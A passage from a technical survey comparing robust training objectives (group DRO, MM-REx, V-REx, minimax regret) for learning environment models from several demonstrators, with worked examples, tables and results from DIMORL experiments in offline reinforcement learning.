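Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, criticise MM-REx on related grounds. The objective is a fixed combination of the worst risk and the total risk, as the second formula shows, so the worst case still comes from a list of M candidates. They doubt that this captures what makes extrapolation hard. They propose a repeated game in which the learner refits its model after each new test distribution and compares its total loss with that of the best single model in hindsight. For strongly convex losses, they prove that no method has a better worst-case guarantee in this game than pooled training or a noisy variant of it. The game does not describe a designer who trains once on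 fixed records, but the result weakens the case for a robust objective where data from new demonstrators will keep arriving and retraining takes little compute.

In at least one setting, extrapolation corresponds to real distributions. In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) study linear predictors with squared error and two training groups. They add γ times a penalty to the pooled risk. The penalty is based on how the groups differ in the average squares and products of their variables. Half the sum equals the worst risk over all real distributions whose averages stay within a bound that widens as γ grows. The penalty is not the variance of the risks, and the proof does not extend to neural networks, so the result supports the general idea more than it supports MM-REx or V-REx.

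### The variance penalty

V-REx drops the explicit worst case and penalises unequal risks directly:

R_V(θ) = β Var(R₁, …, R_M) + Σₑ Rₑ(θ)

With β = 0, every demonstrator counts equally, which matches pooled training if they all supplied the same number of records. Increasing β puts more weight on equalizing the demonstrators' losses relative to reducing their total. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective than MM-REx, and suggest that this is because its gradients are smoother. Under MM-REx, the weights jump whenever a different demonstrator comes to have the highest loss, and the demonstrator with the second-highest loss gets the same negative weight as the one with the lowest.

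The weights in V-REx follow from a short calculation. Write R̄ for the mean risk and use the population variance, which divides by M:

Var = (1/M) Σₑ (Rₑ − R̄)²

A small change in one risk Rₑ changes the variance at the rate (2/M)(Rₑ − R̄). (Changing Rₑ also moves the mean, but that effect cancels because the deviations from the mean add up to zero.) The gradient of the whole objective is therefore

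∇R_V = Σₑ [1 + (2β/M)(Rₑ − R̄)] ∇Rₑ

The expression in square brackets is demonstrator e's current weight in training. The weights always add up to M. Here are the weights for the five demonstrators from the group DRO example, whose mean risk is 0.5.

| Demonstrator's risk | Weight at β = 5 | Weight at β = 12.5 | Weight at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
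| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

At β = 5, V-REx is a mild reweighting. At β = 20, the best-predicted demonstrator has a negative weight, so that part of the gradient step actively makes the model worse on that person's data. The change happens where the lowest weight reaches zero, which is at

β = M / (2(R̄ − R_min)) = 5 / (2 × 0.2) = 12.5

At β = 20, the weight is negative only while the lowest risk is more than 0.125 below the mean.

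It is hard to tell from the V-REx formula what future data it protects against. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, partly answer this by replacing the variance with its square root, the standard deviation s. Their objective, R̄ + λs, equals the largest weighted average of the risks over a set of allowed weights. The weights must add up to 1 and lie within a distance of equal weights that is proportional to λ, but they may be negative. At any point in training, V-REx pushes the model in the same direction as this objective with λ = 2βs/M. The range of reweightings V-REx protects against therefore narrows as the risks get closer together, whereas the range for the standard deviation version stays fixed.

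The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the loss. If the loss is squared position error and the designer switches from centimetres to millimetres, every risk becomes 100 times as large and the variance 10,000 times as large, so β has to be 100 times smaller to have the same effect. In the example, the risks would then run from 30 to 70, and keeping β = 5 would give weights from −39 to 41. Papers also write the objective differently. Krueger and colleagues use the sum of the risks, as in the formula above, while Xie and colleagues use the mean. With five demonstrators, a β of 5 in the sum version is equivalent to a β of 1 in the mean version.

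The standard deviation has the same units as the loss, so λ does not have this problem. Xie and colleagues suggest λ = 1.96/√M, which is 0.8 for six operators. With this λ, R̄ + λs exceeds the population's average risk about 97.5% of the time if the demonstrators are a random sample from a larger population. The 97.5% figure relies on an approximation for large M, so it may be inaccurate for six operators.

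Too strong a penalty hurts performance. Xie and colleagues trained V-REx on images in three styles and tested it on those three and a fourth. Raising the penalty weight from 1 to 100 lowered the worst-style accuracy, whichever style they left out of training. When they left out sketches, it fell from 82.2% to 77.7%.

### Why a higher training risk can be worth accepting

A robust objective can make a model worse on the data it predicts best. The standard argument for accepting this uses Colored MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits that a model must sort into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so shape alone predicts at most 75% of them. Each digit is also red or green, and the colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training group, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test group. A rule based on colour therefore has a lower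 error rate than the best rule based on shape in both training groups (10% and 20%, against 25%), but a much higher one in the test group (90%, against 25%).

| Rule | First training group | Second training group | Test group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| Go by shape | 25% | 25% | 25% |

In training, the colour rule has both a lower average error and a lower worst-group error than the shape rule, so pooled training and group DRO both learn it. The only sign of a problem in the training data is that the colour rule's error rate differs between the groups. If error rates serve as risks, the shape rule has the lower MM-REx objective when α exceeds 0.5 and the lower V-REx objective when β exceeds 80. The test group combines the training distributions with weights of −7 and 8, so it lies far outside the range between them but is still a valid distribution.

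Krueger and colleagues got the following accuracies.

| Method | Training groups | Test group |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Group DRO | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| MM-REx | 72.4% | 66.1% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

V-REx lost 16 points of accuracy in training and gained 52 in the test. But the researchers tuned the settings on the test group, which a designer facing unknown data cannot do. In a benchmark where settings were chosen using only the training groups, V-REx had no real advantage over pooled training. The experiment shows that raising training risks can be necessary, but not that a designer will know when to raise them or by how much.

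Timing was also critical. The best results came from increasing the penalty after about 100 passes through the data. Increasing it earlier, before the network had learned anything useful, pushed the network towards giving the same answer for every image. Increasing it much later had almost no effect, because the network had memorised the training images and both risks were therefore close to zero.

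Equal risks alone are also not enough. Xie and colleagues trained a network on the same task to have equal risks at a prescribed high level. The network did not use shape at all, and versions saved at two points in the same run used opposite colour rules. The term Σₑ Rₑ steers training towards a good predictor among those with equal risks.

A network can rely on colour slightly, so the switch from colour to shape is less sudden than a comparison of two pure rules suggests. A slight reliance c lowers the total risk in proportion to c but raises the variance only in proportion to c², so for small enough c the benefit is greater than the penalty. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, reach the same conclusion with methods from the physics of phase transitions. If the groups are equally hard for a model that ignores its inputs, V-REx shrinks a shortcut gradually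 as β grows but doesn't remove it at any finite β.

Shortcuts of this kind could easily arise in the Square data. Fast operators tend to be skilled and to grip the nut well, so an environment model might learn that a nut stays in place when the arm moves fast. The strength of that association would vary between operators. It would fail for a new policy that moves fast with a bad grip, and the model's predictions would then be too optimistic, which policy training would be especially likely to exploit.

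### When equal risks identify the cause

Under strong assumptions, equal risks are proof that a model has found the true mechanism. Krueger and colleagues prove two theorems about a predictor that has the lowest risk among all those with exactly equal risks. They assume the following:

- The inputs include every direct cause of the target.
- The groups differ only through *interventions* on the inputs, which set an input to some value regardless of what would normally determine it. The mechanism that produces the target stays the same.
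- The noise is equal across inputs, so that even a perfect predictor has the same expected loss at every input.

The first theorem covers linear systems with normally distributed noise and squared error. If the groups include at least three distinct interventions on each input, the predictor's coefficients are the true causal ones. To see why three are enough, suppose that the coefficient on one input is wrong by an amount a, and that an intervention fixes this input at the value v. The prediction error is then av + u, where u collects the noise and the errors from other inputs, and the risk is

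a²v² + 2av × average(u) + average(u²)

This is a quadratic in v, so it can take the same value at two settings of v but not at three. If the risks are equal at three settings, a must be zero. (The proof starts with the wrongly weighted input that comes last in the causal order, so that fixing it leaves the other wrongly weighted inputs alone.)

The second theorem does not assume linearity. It applies to any loss for which the true probabilities are the unique best prediction, but it requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs, which means infinitely many groups.

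An environment model meets some of the theorems' assumptions, since the physics is the same for every operator. But operators don't hold single inputs at fixed values. For a state of 20 numbers and an action of 7, the first theorem would require 81 such interventions, and the Square data has only six operators. The noise is also unequal, since the bounce of a dropped nut is harder to predict than the result of a firm grasp. The theorems explain why equality can be informative, but they don't give a designer a guarantee for such data.

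### Matching the objective to the problem

| Objective | Lowest possible weight on a demonstrator | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Fixed by number of records | Future data will resemble the current mixture |
| Group DRO | 0 | The same demonstrators will return in unknown proportions, and one bad failure matters more than the average |
| MM-REx | −α | Future data may be more extreme in the same directions, and there are only a few groups |
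| V-REx with β below the threshold | Above 0 | The designer wants to narrow the gaps without giving up on anyone's data |
| V-REx with β above the threshold | Negative, with no fixed limit | The designer suspects a shortcut whose strength varies between demonstrators |

Group DRO has the clearest guarantee, but it may put nearly all its weight on one demonstrator, possibly the one with the least reliable data. V-REx spreads the weight over everyone with above-average risk, which is a reason to prefer it when the dataset has few demonstrators and the risk estimates are rough.

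Manoj and Patel (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Linear Regression With Block Lewis Weights*, study another objective between pooled training and group DRO, the average of Rₑ^(p/2), which never produces negative weights. At p = 2 this is the average risk, and as p grows, minimizing it approaches minimizing the worst risk. Each risk's weight in the gradient is proportional to Rₑ^(p/2 − 1). At p = 4, the five demonstrators' weights are proportional to their risks and, scaled to average 1, run from 0.6 to 1.4, exactly as for V-REx with β = 5. Unlike β, p does not need adjusting when the units change. Manoj and Patel's algorithms are for linear regression, but the objective works with any nonnegative loss.

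All these objectives fit one model to every group, which is a mistake if the groups need different predictions, as when a single policy is cloned from operators with incompatible habits. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, when searching for directions in a language model's internal activity that represent concepts such as toxicity. A concept's direction can differ somewhat between contexts, and using a single direction discards that difference. They learned a shared direction, optionally with a V-REx or group DRO penalty, plus a separate correction for each context. When the link between context and label changed, this method measured the concepts more accurately than a single direction trained with V-REx or group DRO.

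For an environment model, V-REx with β below the threshold is a reasonable first choice. A larger β should have a specific justification, such as a pooled model that does well on every training demonstrator but badly on each held-out one.

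## Applying the variance penalty to an environment model

The most direct test of V-REx on data from several demonstrators is DIMORL (domain-invariant model-based offline reinforcement learning), which Clark and colleagues presented at a NeurIPS workshop in 2022. DIMORL adds the variance penalty to an existing algorithm and changes little else. Clark's dissertation, *Domain Generalisation for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the settings in more detail and reports earlier experiments on slightly different data.

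### The algorithm

The existing algorithm is MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation), from 2020. It trains a policy inside a learned environment model and deducts from the reward wherever the model is unsure. With the penalty added, the procedure is as follows:

1. Train an ensemble of environment models on the pooled records until they stop improving.
2. Train them for as many epochs again (passes through the data) with the variance penalty switched on.
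3. Starting from recorded states, let the current policy act inside the models for a few steps at a time. These short simulated runs are called *rollouts*.
4. Deduct λ times the models' uncertainty from each predicted reward.
5. Update the policy on a mixture of simulated and recorded steps, then go back to step 3.

Each model in the ensemble is a neural network with four hidden layers of 200 units. Given a state and an action, it predicts a normal distribution for every number in the next state and for the reward, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Leaving out constants, the loss for an observed value x is

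(x − μ)²/σ² + log σ²

The first term penalises errors, more heavily when the model is confident. The second term rewards confidence. If a prediction is off by 1, the loss is 1 when σ = 1 but about 95 when σ = 0.1. So a high risk on some demonstrator may mean that the model is overconfident there, rather than that its predictions are far off.

In Clark's version, the pooled phase uses batches of 256 records and stops after five consecutive epochs in which no model in the ensemble improves by more than 1% on 1,000 held-out records. These are single records rather than whole trajectories, so the test is easy.

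The second phase adds β times the variance of the risks Rₑ to the objective, where Rₑ is the loss above averaged over demonstrator e's records. Adding the penalty late gives the network time to learn something useful first, which also mattered in the Colored MNIST experiments. The comparison models with β = 0 also go through the second phase, so they train for just as long.

With five demonstrators and β = 10, a demonstrator's weight in the gradient turns negative once their risk is more than 0.25 below the mean. With β = 1, the gap has to exceed 2.5.

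Training became unstable when the second phase began, and both the sum and the variance of the risks fluctuated. Neither making the batch five times as large nor changing the learning rate helped notably. Batch size was a possible cause because a batch of 256 records contains only about 51 from each demonstrator, and chance differences between such small samples look like real differences in risk.

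Rollouts last 5 or 10 steps, although a full attempt at the task lasts 1,000. They are short because errors build up as each prediction becomes the input to the next. At every step the algorithm picks one model from the ensemble at random, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit any single model's mistakes.

The reward deduction replaces the predicted reward r̂ with

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λ × u(s, a)

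where u is the largest spread that any model in the ensemble predicts, combined over all the outputs. Suppose that a simulated robot expects to gain 8 points from a step and that λ = 5. If u is 0.4, the step is worth 6 points. If u is 2, it is worth −2, and the policy will learn to avoid it. If u really were an upper bound on the harm from model errors, a policy's total reward after deductions would never exceed what it would earn in reality.

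The predicted spread is not such a bound. When Clark compared it with the models' actual errors, the correlation was positive but very weak. One reason may be that σ reflects irreducible noise as well as a lack of data, and a model with too little data may still predict a small σ and be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual measure in MOPO-style methods as the disagreement between the models in the ensemble, which is meant to capture only the lack of data. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) points out that the original MOPO experiments tried only the largest predicted noise and that other researchers added alternatives in 2022.

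For step 5, DIMORL uses *soft actor-critic*, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm with two parts. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and the actor is the policy, which learns to choose actions that the critic rates highly. ("Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping some randomness in the actions.) The critic learns by moving its estimate towards

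r̃ + γ × Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the policy would take next and γ, slightly below 1, discounts later rewards. The critic thus learns partly from its own estimates. If these are wrong in states where it has no data to correct them, the errors can feed on themselves until the estimates run away. Of the steps used for these updates, 95% are simulated and 5% come from the records.

### The demonstrators

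Clark and colleagues built Novice, Mixed and Experienced datasets for each of three tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, nine datasets in total. Each dataset contains 20,000 records from each of five demonstrators. They ran each experiment with three random seeds, which set the random choices made in training.

All the demonstrators are programs. In Clark's dissertation, they are policies saved at different stages of training, plus one that acts at random. The unskilled policies do not hesitate, change their minds, or drop a nut and go back for it as a human novice might, so the results may not carry over to people.

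The dissertation uses one task, HalfCheetah, in which a two-dimensional robot must run forward as fast as it can without wasting effort. A program that acts at random scores about −280 in 1,000 steps, and a fully trained one scores about 12,100. The Mixed dataset combines data from the random program and four trained ones, whose average scores range from about 5,200 to 10,500.

Before mixing demonstrators, Clark trained a separate model on 100,000 records from each demonstrator, then trained a policy inside each model. These are the results for one family of demonstrators.

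| Demonstrator's own score | Score of the policy trained on its records |
|---|---|
| 5,647 | 7,961 |
| 7,387 | 6,058 |
| 8,981 | −124 |
| 10,534 | 181 |
| 13,834 | −657 |
| 14,718 | −323 |

The least skilled demonstrator's records led to the best policy, which also beat the demonstrator. Records from the four most skilled led to policies that hardly ran, probably because skilled demonstrators' records cover a narrow range of states. More data helped in some cases. With a million records, data from the demonstrator that scored 10,534 led to a policy that scored 9,124, but data from the two best demonstrators still led to policies that scored only 450 and −302. All the runs used the same λ and rollout length, so a few might have done better with other settings. Even so, these results are stronger evidence for keeping unskilled records in an environment model's training data than anything in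 the comparison of objectives.

### Effect on the environment model

Clark and colleagues found that the penalty improved both the average and the worst-case log-likelihood on held-out demonstrators in every dataset, which is the clearest result in the penalty's favour. Log-likelihood is high when a model gives high probability to what actually happened. Apart from constants and scale, it is the loss above with the sign reversed.

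The dissertation's figures for HalfCheetah are less uniform.

| Training data | β | Log-likelihood on the training demonstrators | Average on held-out data | Worst held-out dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0 | 29 | −4,653 | −47,804 |
| Novice | 10 | 14 | −432 | −4,660 |
| Mixed | 0 | 34 | 55 | −183 |
| Mixed | 10 | 23 | 14 | −28 |

With the variance penalty, the model did worse on its training demonstrators and better on the worst held-out demonstrator in both datasets. On the Mixed data, though, the held-out average fell from 55 to 14. The penalty reduced accuracy on many fairly easy demonstrators and improved it somewhat on a few hard ones.

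Huge negative numbers such as −47,804 come mainly from overconfidence, so squared error is a useful second measure. With the Novice data, the average squared error on held-out data fell from 8.6 without the penalty to 4.0 at β = 10, so the predictions themselves improved. With the Mixed data, it rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.72. The worst squared error for the Novice models rose from 49 without the penalty to 199 at β = 1, then fell to 20 at β = 10.

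A model could also make its risks more equal by predicting a large σ everywhere, which would be useless. Clark checked for this with the Novice data and found that the predicted variances became more uniform, but partly because they fell on many of the held-out datasets.

Some of the penalty's advantage over β = 0 may come from preventing harm caused by over-training. When Clark trained single-demonstrator models for four times as many epochs, they improved on their own demonstrator and got worse on others. The extra epochs in the second phase may harm the β = 0 models in the same way. A comparison with pooled models stopped after the first phase would show how much of the advantage this explains.

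The choice of demonstrators mattered far more than the choice of objective. Without the penalty, replacing the Novice data with the Mixed data improved the worst held-out log-likelihood from −47,804 to −183. Keeping the Novice data and adding the penalty improved it only to −4,660. A designer who can still influence data collection should focus on that first.

### Effect on the policy

Policies trained in penalised models came first on six of the nine datasets. Clark and colleagues also saw fewer runs in which the critic's estimates diverged. On HalfCheetah Experienced, with λ = 5 and rollouts of 10 steps, the policy scored −239 without the penalty and 4,547 with the penalty at β = 10.

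The best policy used a β above zero in six of the nine datasets, which is weak evidence that the penalty helps. The researchers tried four values of β, three of them above zero. If β made no difference, each value would be equally likely to produce the best policy, and a value above zero would win in 9 × 3/4 = 6.75 datasets on average, slightly more than the six observed. (This calculation is not from the paper, and it assumes equally many runs for each β.) Chance alone would produce six or more wins 83% of the time and nine wins 7.5% of the time, so even nine wins would not have been conclusive. The count also doesn't reflect the size of each win.

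The penalty lowered some scores. On HalfCheetah Novice, the best policy without the penalty scored 9,056 and the best with it scored 8,157. On the dissertation's Novice set, which has a different mix of demonstrators, the penalty raised the score from 5,000 to 7,186. The effect is hard to rely on because it changes sign between two sets of novices on the same task.

Many policies also stayed far below the best demonstrator in their data. On HalfCheetah Mixed, the policy scored 6,687, compared with 11,032 for the best demonstrator. MOPO is probably the cause, since *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) remarks that it often fails to reach expert level even when the dataset includes expert behaviour. When good demonstrations exist, the designer should therefore compare the finished policy with a clone of the best demonstrator.

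A fairer test of the penalty compares one fixed β with β = 0 at the same λ and rollout length. The dissertation includes the scores needed for this comparison on HalfCheetah. Each score is an average over three runs, except where some runs failed before finishing.

| Data and rollout length | λ = 0, β = 0 | λ = 0, β = 10 | λ = 5, β = 0 | λ = 5, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, 5 steps | 4,936 | 7,186 | 3,424 | 4,734 |
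| Novice, 10 steps | No run finished | 4,238 (two runs) | No run finished | 5,474 (one run) |
| Mixed, 5 steps | 6,834 | 3,256 | 2,212 | 7,571 |
| Mixed, 10 steps | −308 | 2,990 | −420 | 8,128 |

Here β = 10 does better in seven of the eight comparisons, or ten of twelve including the runs with λ = 1. The comparisons are not independent, because they reuse the same environment models, and β = 10 is singled out partly because it did best. With the Novice data and 5-step rollouts, β = 5 was worse than no penalty at every λ. In preliminary runs, β values of 0.1 and 1 typically made no notable difference to the policies, which counts against the advice to start with a mild penalty.

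The evidence for the penalty is strongest with 10-step rollouts. Without the penalty, the three Mixed policies at λ = 5 all failed, averaging −420 with a standard deviation of 50. With it, they averaged 8,128 with a standard deviation of 1,053. But a designer could also avoid the failure by using 5-step rollouts, where the best setting without the penalty scored 7,642. That is 486 points lower, which is less than the standard error of the difference, roughly 700 to 900 points with three runs each.

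The penalty may be most useful for preventing failed runs. The best Novice result without it was an average of 5,000 with a standard deviation of 3,757. Two runs at about 7,650 and one at about −300 would give almost the same figures, and in that case the successful runs would have beaten the penalised average of 7,186. Fewer failures would still be a real benefit, because a designer working offline usually can't try a dozen settings and keep the best, whereas Clark measured every policy in the true simulator.

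Other spreads were just as wide. With the Mixed data, β = 5, λ = 1 and 10-step rollouts, the average was 5,330 and the standard deviation 5,716. Small changes in procedure mattered too. In a side experiment by Clark and colleagues, one extra epoch of training gave a score of 8,128, compared with 4,616 in their main results. The dissertation reports the same 8,128 for its slightly different Mixed set, so the extra epoch may not explain the whole gap. The gap of about 3,500 points is larger than most of the differences one might attribute to β.

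### Why a better model may not give a better policy

Clark and colleagues found no correlation between a model's likelihood on held-out demonstrators and the score of the policy trained in it. In the dissertation's single-demonstrator runs, models trained on a million records were worse on unfamiliar demonstrators than models trained on 100,000, yet they generally produced better policies. Rollouts start from recorded states and last only a few steps, so policy training depends mostly on accurate predictions close to the data. A measure that averages over very different demonstrators, or reports the worst result among them, may test the model on states the policy never reaches.

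Starting the rollouts from unfamiliar states tests whether the model works away from its data. Neither study obtained a good policy this way. In the dissertation, the best average for models trained on the Mixed data was 1,173, with β = 10, against 7,571 from familiar states with the same β, λ and rollout length. The penalty let more of the runs from unfamiliar states finish, but finishing with a score of −300 is little improvement.

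Policies also continued to exploit model errors, scoring higher in the learned models than in the true simulator. Clark found that a larger reward deduction reduced this gap more than anything else did. The variance penalty did not make the models' estimates of policy scores noticeably more accurate, so it could not replace the deduction. With the Mixed data, the models trained with the variance penalty did best at λ = 5, the largest value tried.

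The two mechanisms also interfere with each other. In the dissertation, a higher β narrowed the range of spreads that the models could predict, which limits u and therefore the deduction. The same λ may therefore produce different amounts of caution at β = 0 and β = 10. The λ = 0 columns of the table avoid this problem because they have no deduction. In those columns, the variance penalty still helped in three of the four comparisons, but it cut the score by more than half with the Mixed data and 5-step rollouts.

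In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) give another reason why accuracy may not be enough. They replaced the learned model with the true simulator, which eliminated prediction errors, and kept everything else the same. Existing MOPO-type methods then failed on most of the tasks.

Sims and colleagues identify the short rollouts as the cause. Suppose a rollout lasts 5 steps and a certain state is at least 5 steps away from every recorded state. The policy can reach that state only at the end of a rollout, so it never takes an action there. The state can appear in the critic's update as s′ but never as s, so the critic uses its value without ever learning it. If the initial guess is too high, the policy steers towards that state, and the error spreads backwards to other states. In one of their running tasks, the critic's estimates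 exploded although the simulated rewards stayed below 10 per step. With a perfect model, the uncertainty deduction is zero, so it no longer keeps the policy away from such states. They conclude that this accidental protection was the deduction's main benefit.

The same problem probably doesn't explain all of DIMORL's failed runs. Longer rollouts should reduce it, since the policy acts in more states, but in the dissertation failures became more common when rollouts went from 5 steps to 10, which fits accumulating model errors better. In the failed Mixed runs that Clark examined, the critic's estimates also ran towards minus infinity, whereas Sims and colleagues describe overestimation. (Negative values were normal because the deductions were larger than the rewards, but an estimate that falls without limit can't be correct when rewards are bounded.) Still, a designer who sees a policy collapse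 shouldn't assume that the environment model is at fault. Running the same procedure in a simple simulator with known dynamics would show whether the policy training works when the model is perfect.

### Work since 2022

As of December 2026, no one seems to have replicated DIMORL or tested it directly on human demonstrators or with larger models. The evidence for it is still limited to small networks, simulated demonstrators and three seeds. Nobody knows whether the penalty would help a modern environment model trained on millions of times as much data. It might have little effect there, because a network that fits every demonstrator almost perfectly already has nearly equal risks across them.

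*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) still uses MOPO's uncertainty deduction, applying it to a learned model of real robots with PPO instead of soft actor-critic. This is evidence for the deduction but not for the variance penalty.

Most recent work on data from several sources deals with sources whose environments differ. The closest such work to DIMORL is *Learning Sequential Decisions from Multiple Sources via Group-Robust Markov Decision Processes* by Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026). They use the example of hospitals where the same treatment may affect similar patients differently, and they want one treatment policy that works acceptably in all of them. They apply group DRO's worst-case idea to the policy's expected total reward, whereas DIMORL applies its penalty to the model's prediction loss.

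Their method describes each state and action by a set of shared features and estimates, for each hospital, how much future reward goes with each feature. It then takes the lowest estimate for each feature. Suppose two features each make up half of a patient's description. Hospital A's estimates for them are 4 and 7, and hospital B's are 6 and 5. Both hospitals give this patient a value of 5.5, but the robust value is the average of 4 and 5, which is 4.5. The method thus guards against a hospital that combines the lowest estimates from both, but its value is somewhat too low for the two hospitals that exist. It also makes a second deduction for estimates based on little data.

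Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best robust policy. The bound depends on the hospital with the fewest records, while the number of hospitals adds only a logarithmic factor. One small hospital can therefore loosen the bound for all of them, so they suggest pooling similar hospitals. On records of multiple sclerosis treatment, their estimates from held-out data suggest that the learned policy does better than the alternatives for the worst-off data source.

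This does not replace DIMORL for the six operators and their robot arm. They share one environment, so with unlimited data the estimates for all six would agree and taking the lowest would change nothing. That leaves only the deduction for scarce data, which doesn't need demonstrator labels. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 study of the shared-environment case, in which sources that follow different policies learn a common policy without merging their data. That study does not aim to make one environment model equally reliable for every source.

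*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) also concerns differences between environments. It combines data from a source robot and a target robot that move differently. In one experiment the two datasets also came from policies of different skill, and the method had the best score on 12 of 16 combinations. Stoyanova and Tavakol (2025), in *Cross-Domain Generalization with Reverse Dynamics Models in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also study changes of domain, not of demonstrator.

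Like DIMORL, the older *DROMO* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2021) adds a variance term to model-based offline learning, so the two are easy to confuse. *DROMO* penalises variation in the critic's estimates across actions. It does not use information about which demonstrator produced each record, so it cannot even out the risks between demonstrators.

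## Correcting for demonstrators who are noisier than others

A robust objective gives extra weight to demonstrators whom the model predicts badly. This helps only if the model can learn to predict them better. If it predicts them badly because their behaviour is partly random, the extra weight makes its predictions worse for everyone else without improving them for the noisy demonstrators.

In the earlier table of invented losses, the pooled model had a risk of 0.40 on both demonstrator C and demonstrator D, but models trained on each demonstrator's records alone had risks of 0.12 for C and 0.41 for D. Group DRO and V-REx use only the pooled model's risks, so they give C and D the same weight despite this difference.

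### How noise enters the risk

Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, set out the problem for squared error. The risk of a model h on demonstrator e is the sum of two parts:

Rₑ(h) = average of (h(x) − h₀(x))² + average variance of y given x

Here h₀(x) is the true average of y for the input x. The variance is irreducible noise, so only the distance from h to h₀ depends on the model. With a single group, the noise is constant, so minimising the loss also minimises this distance. With several groups, the noise can differ between groups, so comparing their risks partly means comparing their noise.

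In behaviour cloning, y is the action, and a novice who hesitates, overshoots and corrects adds noise to it by acting differently in states that the records show as identical. Unskilled people probably act less predictably on the whole, but an expert with three ways of grasping the nut is harder to predict than a novice who always makes the same mistake.

An environment model is affected only by noise in the consequences of actions, but this noise can still differ between operators. With the loss that DIMORL uses, the lowest possible risk for a normally distributed outcome with standard deviation σ is 1 + log σ², which is −3.6 for σ = 0.1 and 1 for σ = 1. Even a perfect model would therefore have a much lower risk on an operator who holds the nut firmly than on one who keeps dropping it, and the variance penalty would push the model away from perfection. The HalfCheetah experiments could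 not reveal this problem because the simulator's dynamics contain no randomness.

### What noise does to the variance penalty

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. Their method does not distinguish underfitting from inherent noise, so it can force a model to make equally bad predictions everywhere, even where some of the data is easy to predict. They tested it on simulated data with a target Y, a cause X₁ and an effect X₂. In the simplest version,

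Y = X₁ + noise

X₂ = Y + further noise

The model predicts Y as aX₁ + bX₂. If X₁ has variance σ₁², the noise in Y has variance σ_Y² and the noise in X₂ has variance σ₂², the risk is

(a + b − 1)²σ₁² + (b − 1)²σ_Y² + b²σ₂²

The causal model has a = 1 and b = 0. If only σ₂ differs between groups, the risks are equal only when b = 0, and the best a is then 1, so equalising the risks gives the causal model. If only σ_Y differs, the risks are equal only when b = 1, and the best a is then 0, so equalising the risks gives a model that predicts Y entirely from its effect.

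A cloned driving policy could fail in the same way. Suppose Y is braking and X₂ is a brake light visible on the dashboard. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on will match the records well but never start to brake.

The experimental results matched the algebra. The average squared error in the estimated coefficients was at most 0.008 when σ₂ varied, but when σ_Y varied, the error in the coefficients on the effects reached 19.2 in one version of the task. In that version, the error was 0.10 for *invariant risk minimisation*, a method for finding features on which the same final layer is best in every group. This method tolerates unequal noise better because it requires only the average of Y for given features to stay the same, not the spread around it.

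Krueger and colleagues also tried to correct for noise by subtracting the total variance of Y in each group from that group's risk. This did not solve the problem, and it raised the error from 0.001 to 0.82 in a task the method had previously handled. A likely reason is that the total variance includes the part of Y's variance that the inputs explain. After the subtraction, even the correct model has unequal scores if the inputs vary more in one group than in another.

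The method can still work when noise is unequal. The same study trained reinforcement learning agents on two simulated control tasks with misleading features in the observations. The amount of noise varied naturally with the environment and the policy, yet the method did better than both invariant risk minimisation and pooled training.

### Regret instead of risk

To correct for noise properly, the designer has to subtract the lowest risk that any model could achieve on the group. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, build their objective on this difference, the *regret*:

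regretₑ(θ) = Rₑ(θ) − min over θ′ of Rₑ(θ′)

*Minimax regret* chooses θ to make the largest regret as small as possible. Noise raises both terms equally, so it cancels.

Their example has two groups and two candidate models. In one group, every outcome is 0.1. In the other, outcomes are 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average is 0.5. Each model predicts the same number for everyone, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is squared error. The equivalent in cloning is one operator who always moves the arm at speed 0.1 in a certain state, and another who either stops or moves at full speed, at random.

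A prediction of 0.3 misses the steady operator's action by 0.2, which gives a risk of 0.04. It misses the random operator's action by 0.3 half the time and by 0.7 the other half, which gives a risk of (0.09 + 0.49)/2 = 0.29. A prediction of 0.6 gives a risk of 0.25 for the steady operator and 0.26 for the random one.

| Prediction | Risk, steady operator | Risk, random operator | Regret, steady operator | Regret, random operator |
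|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO selects 0.6 because its worst risk is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. But 0.25 of each figure is noise that no prediction can remove. Choosing 0.6 lowers the risk on the random operator by 0.03 but raises the risk on the steady one by 0.21. Minimax regret selects 0.3 because its worst regret is 0.03, compared with 0.21 for 0.6.

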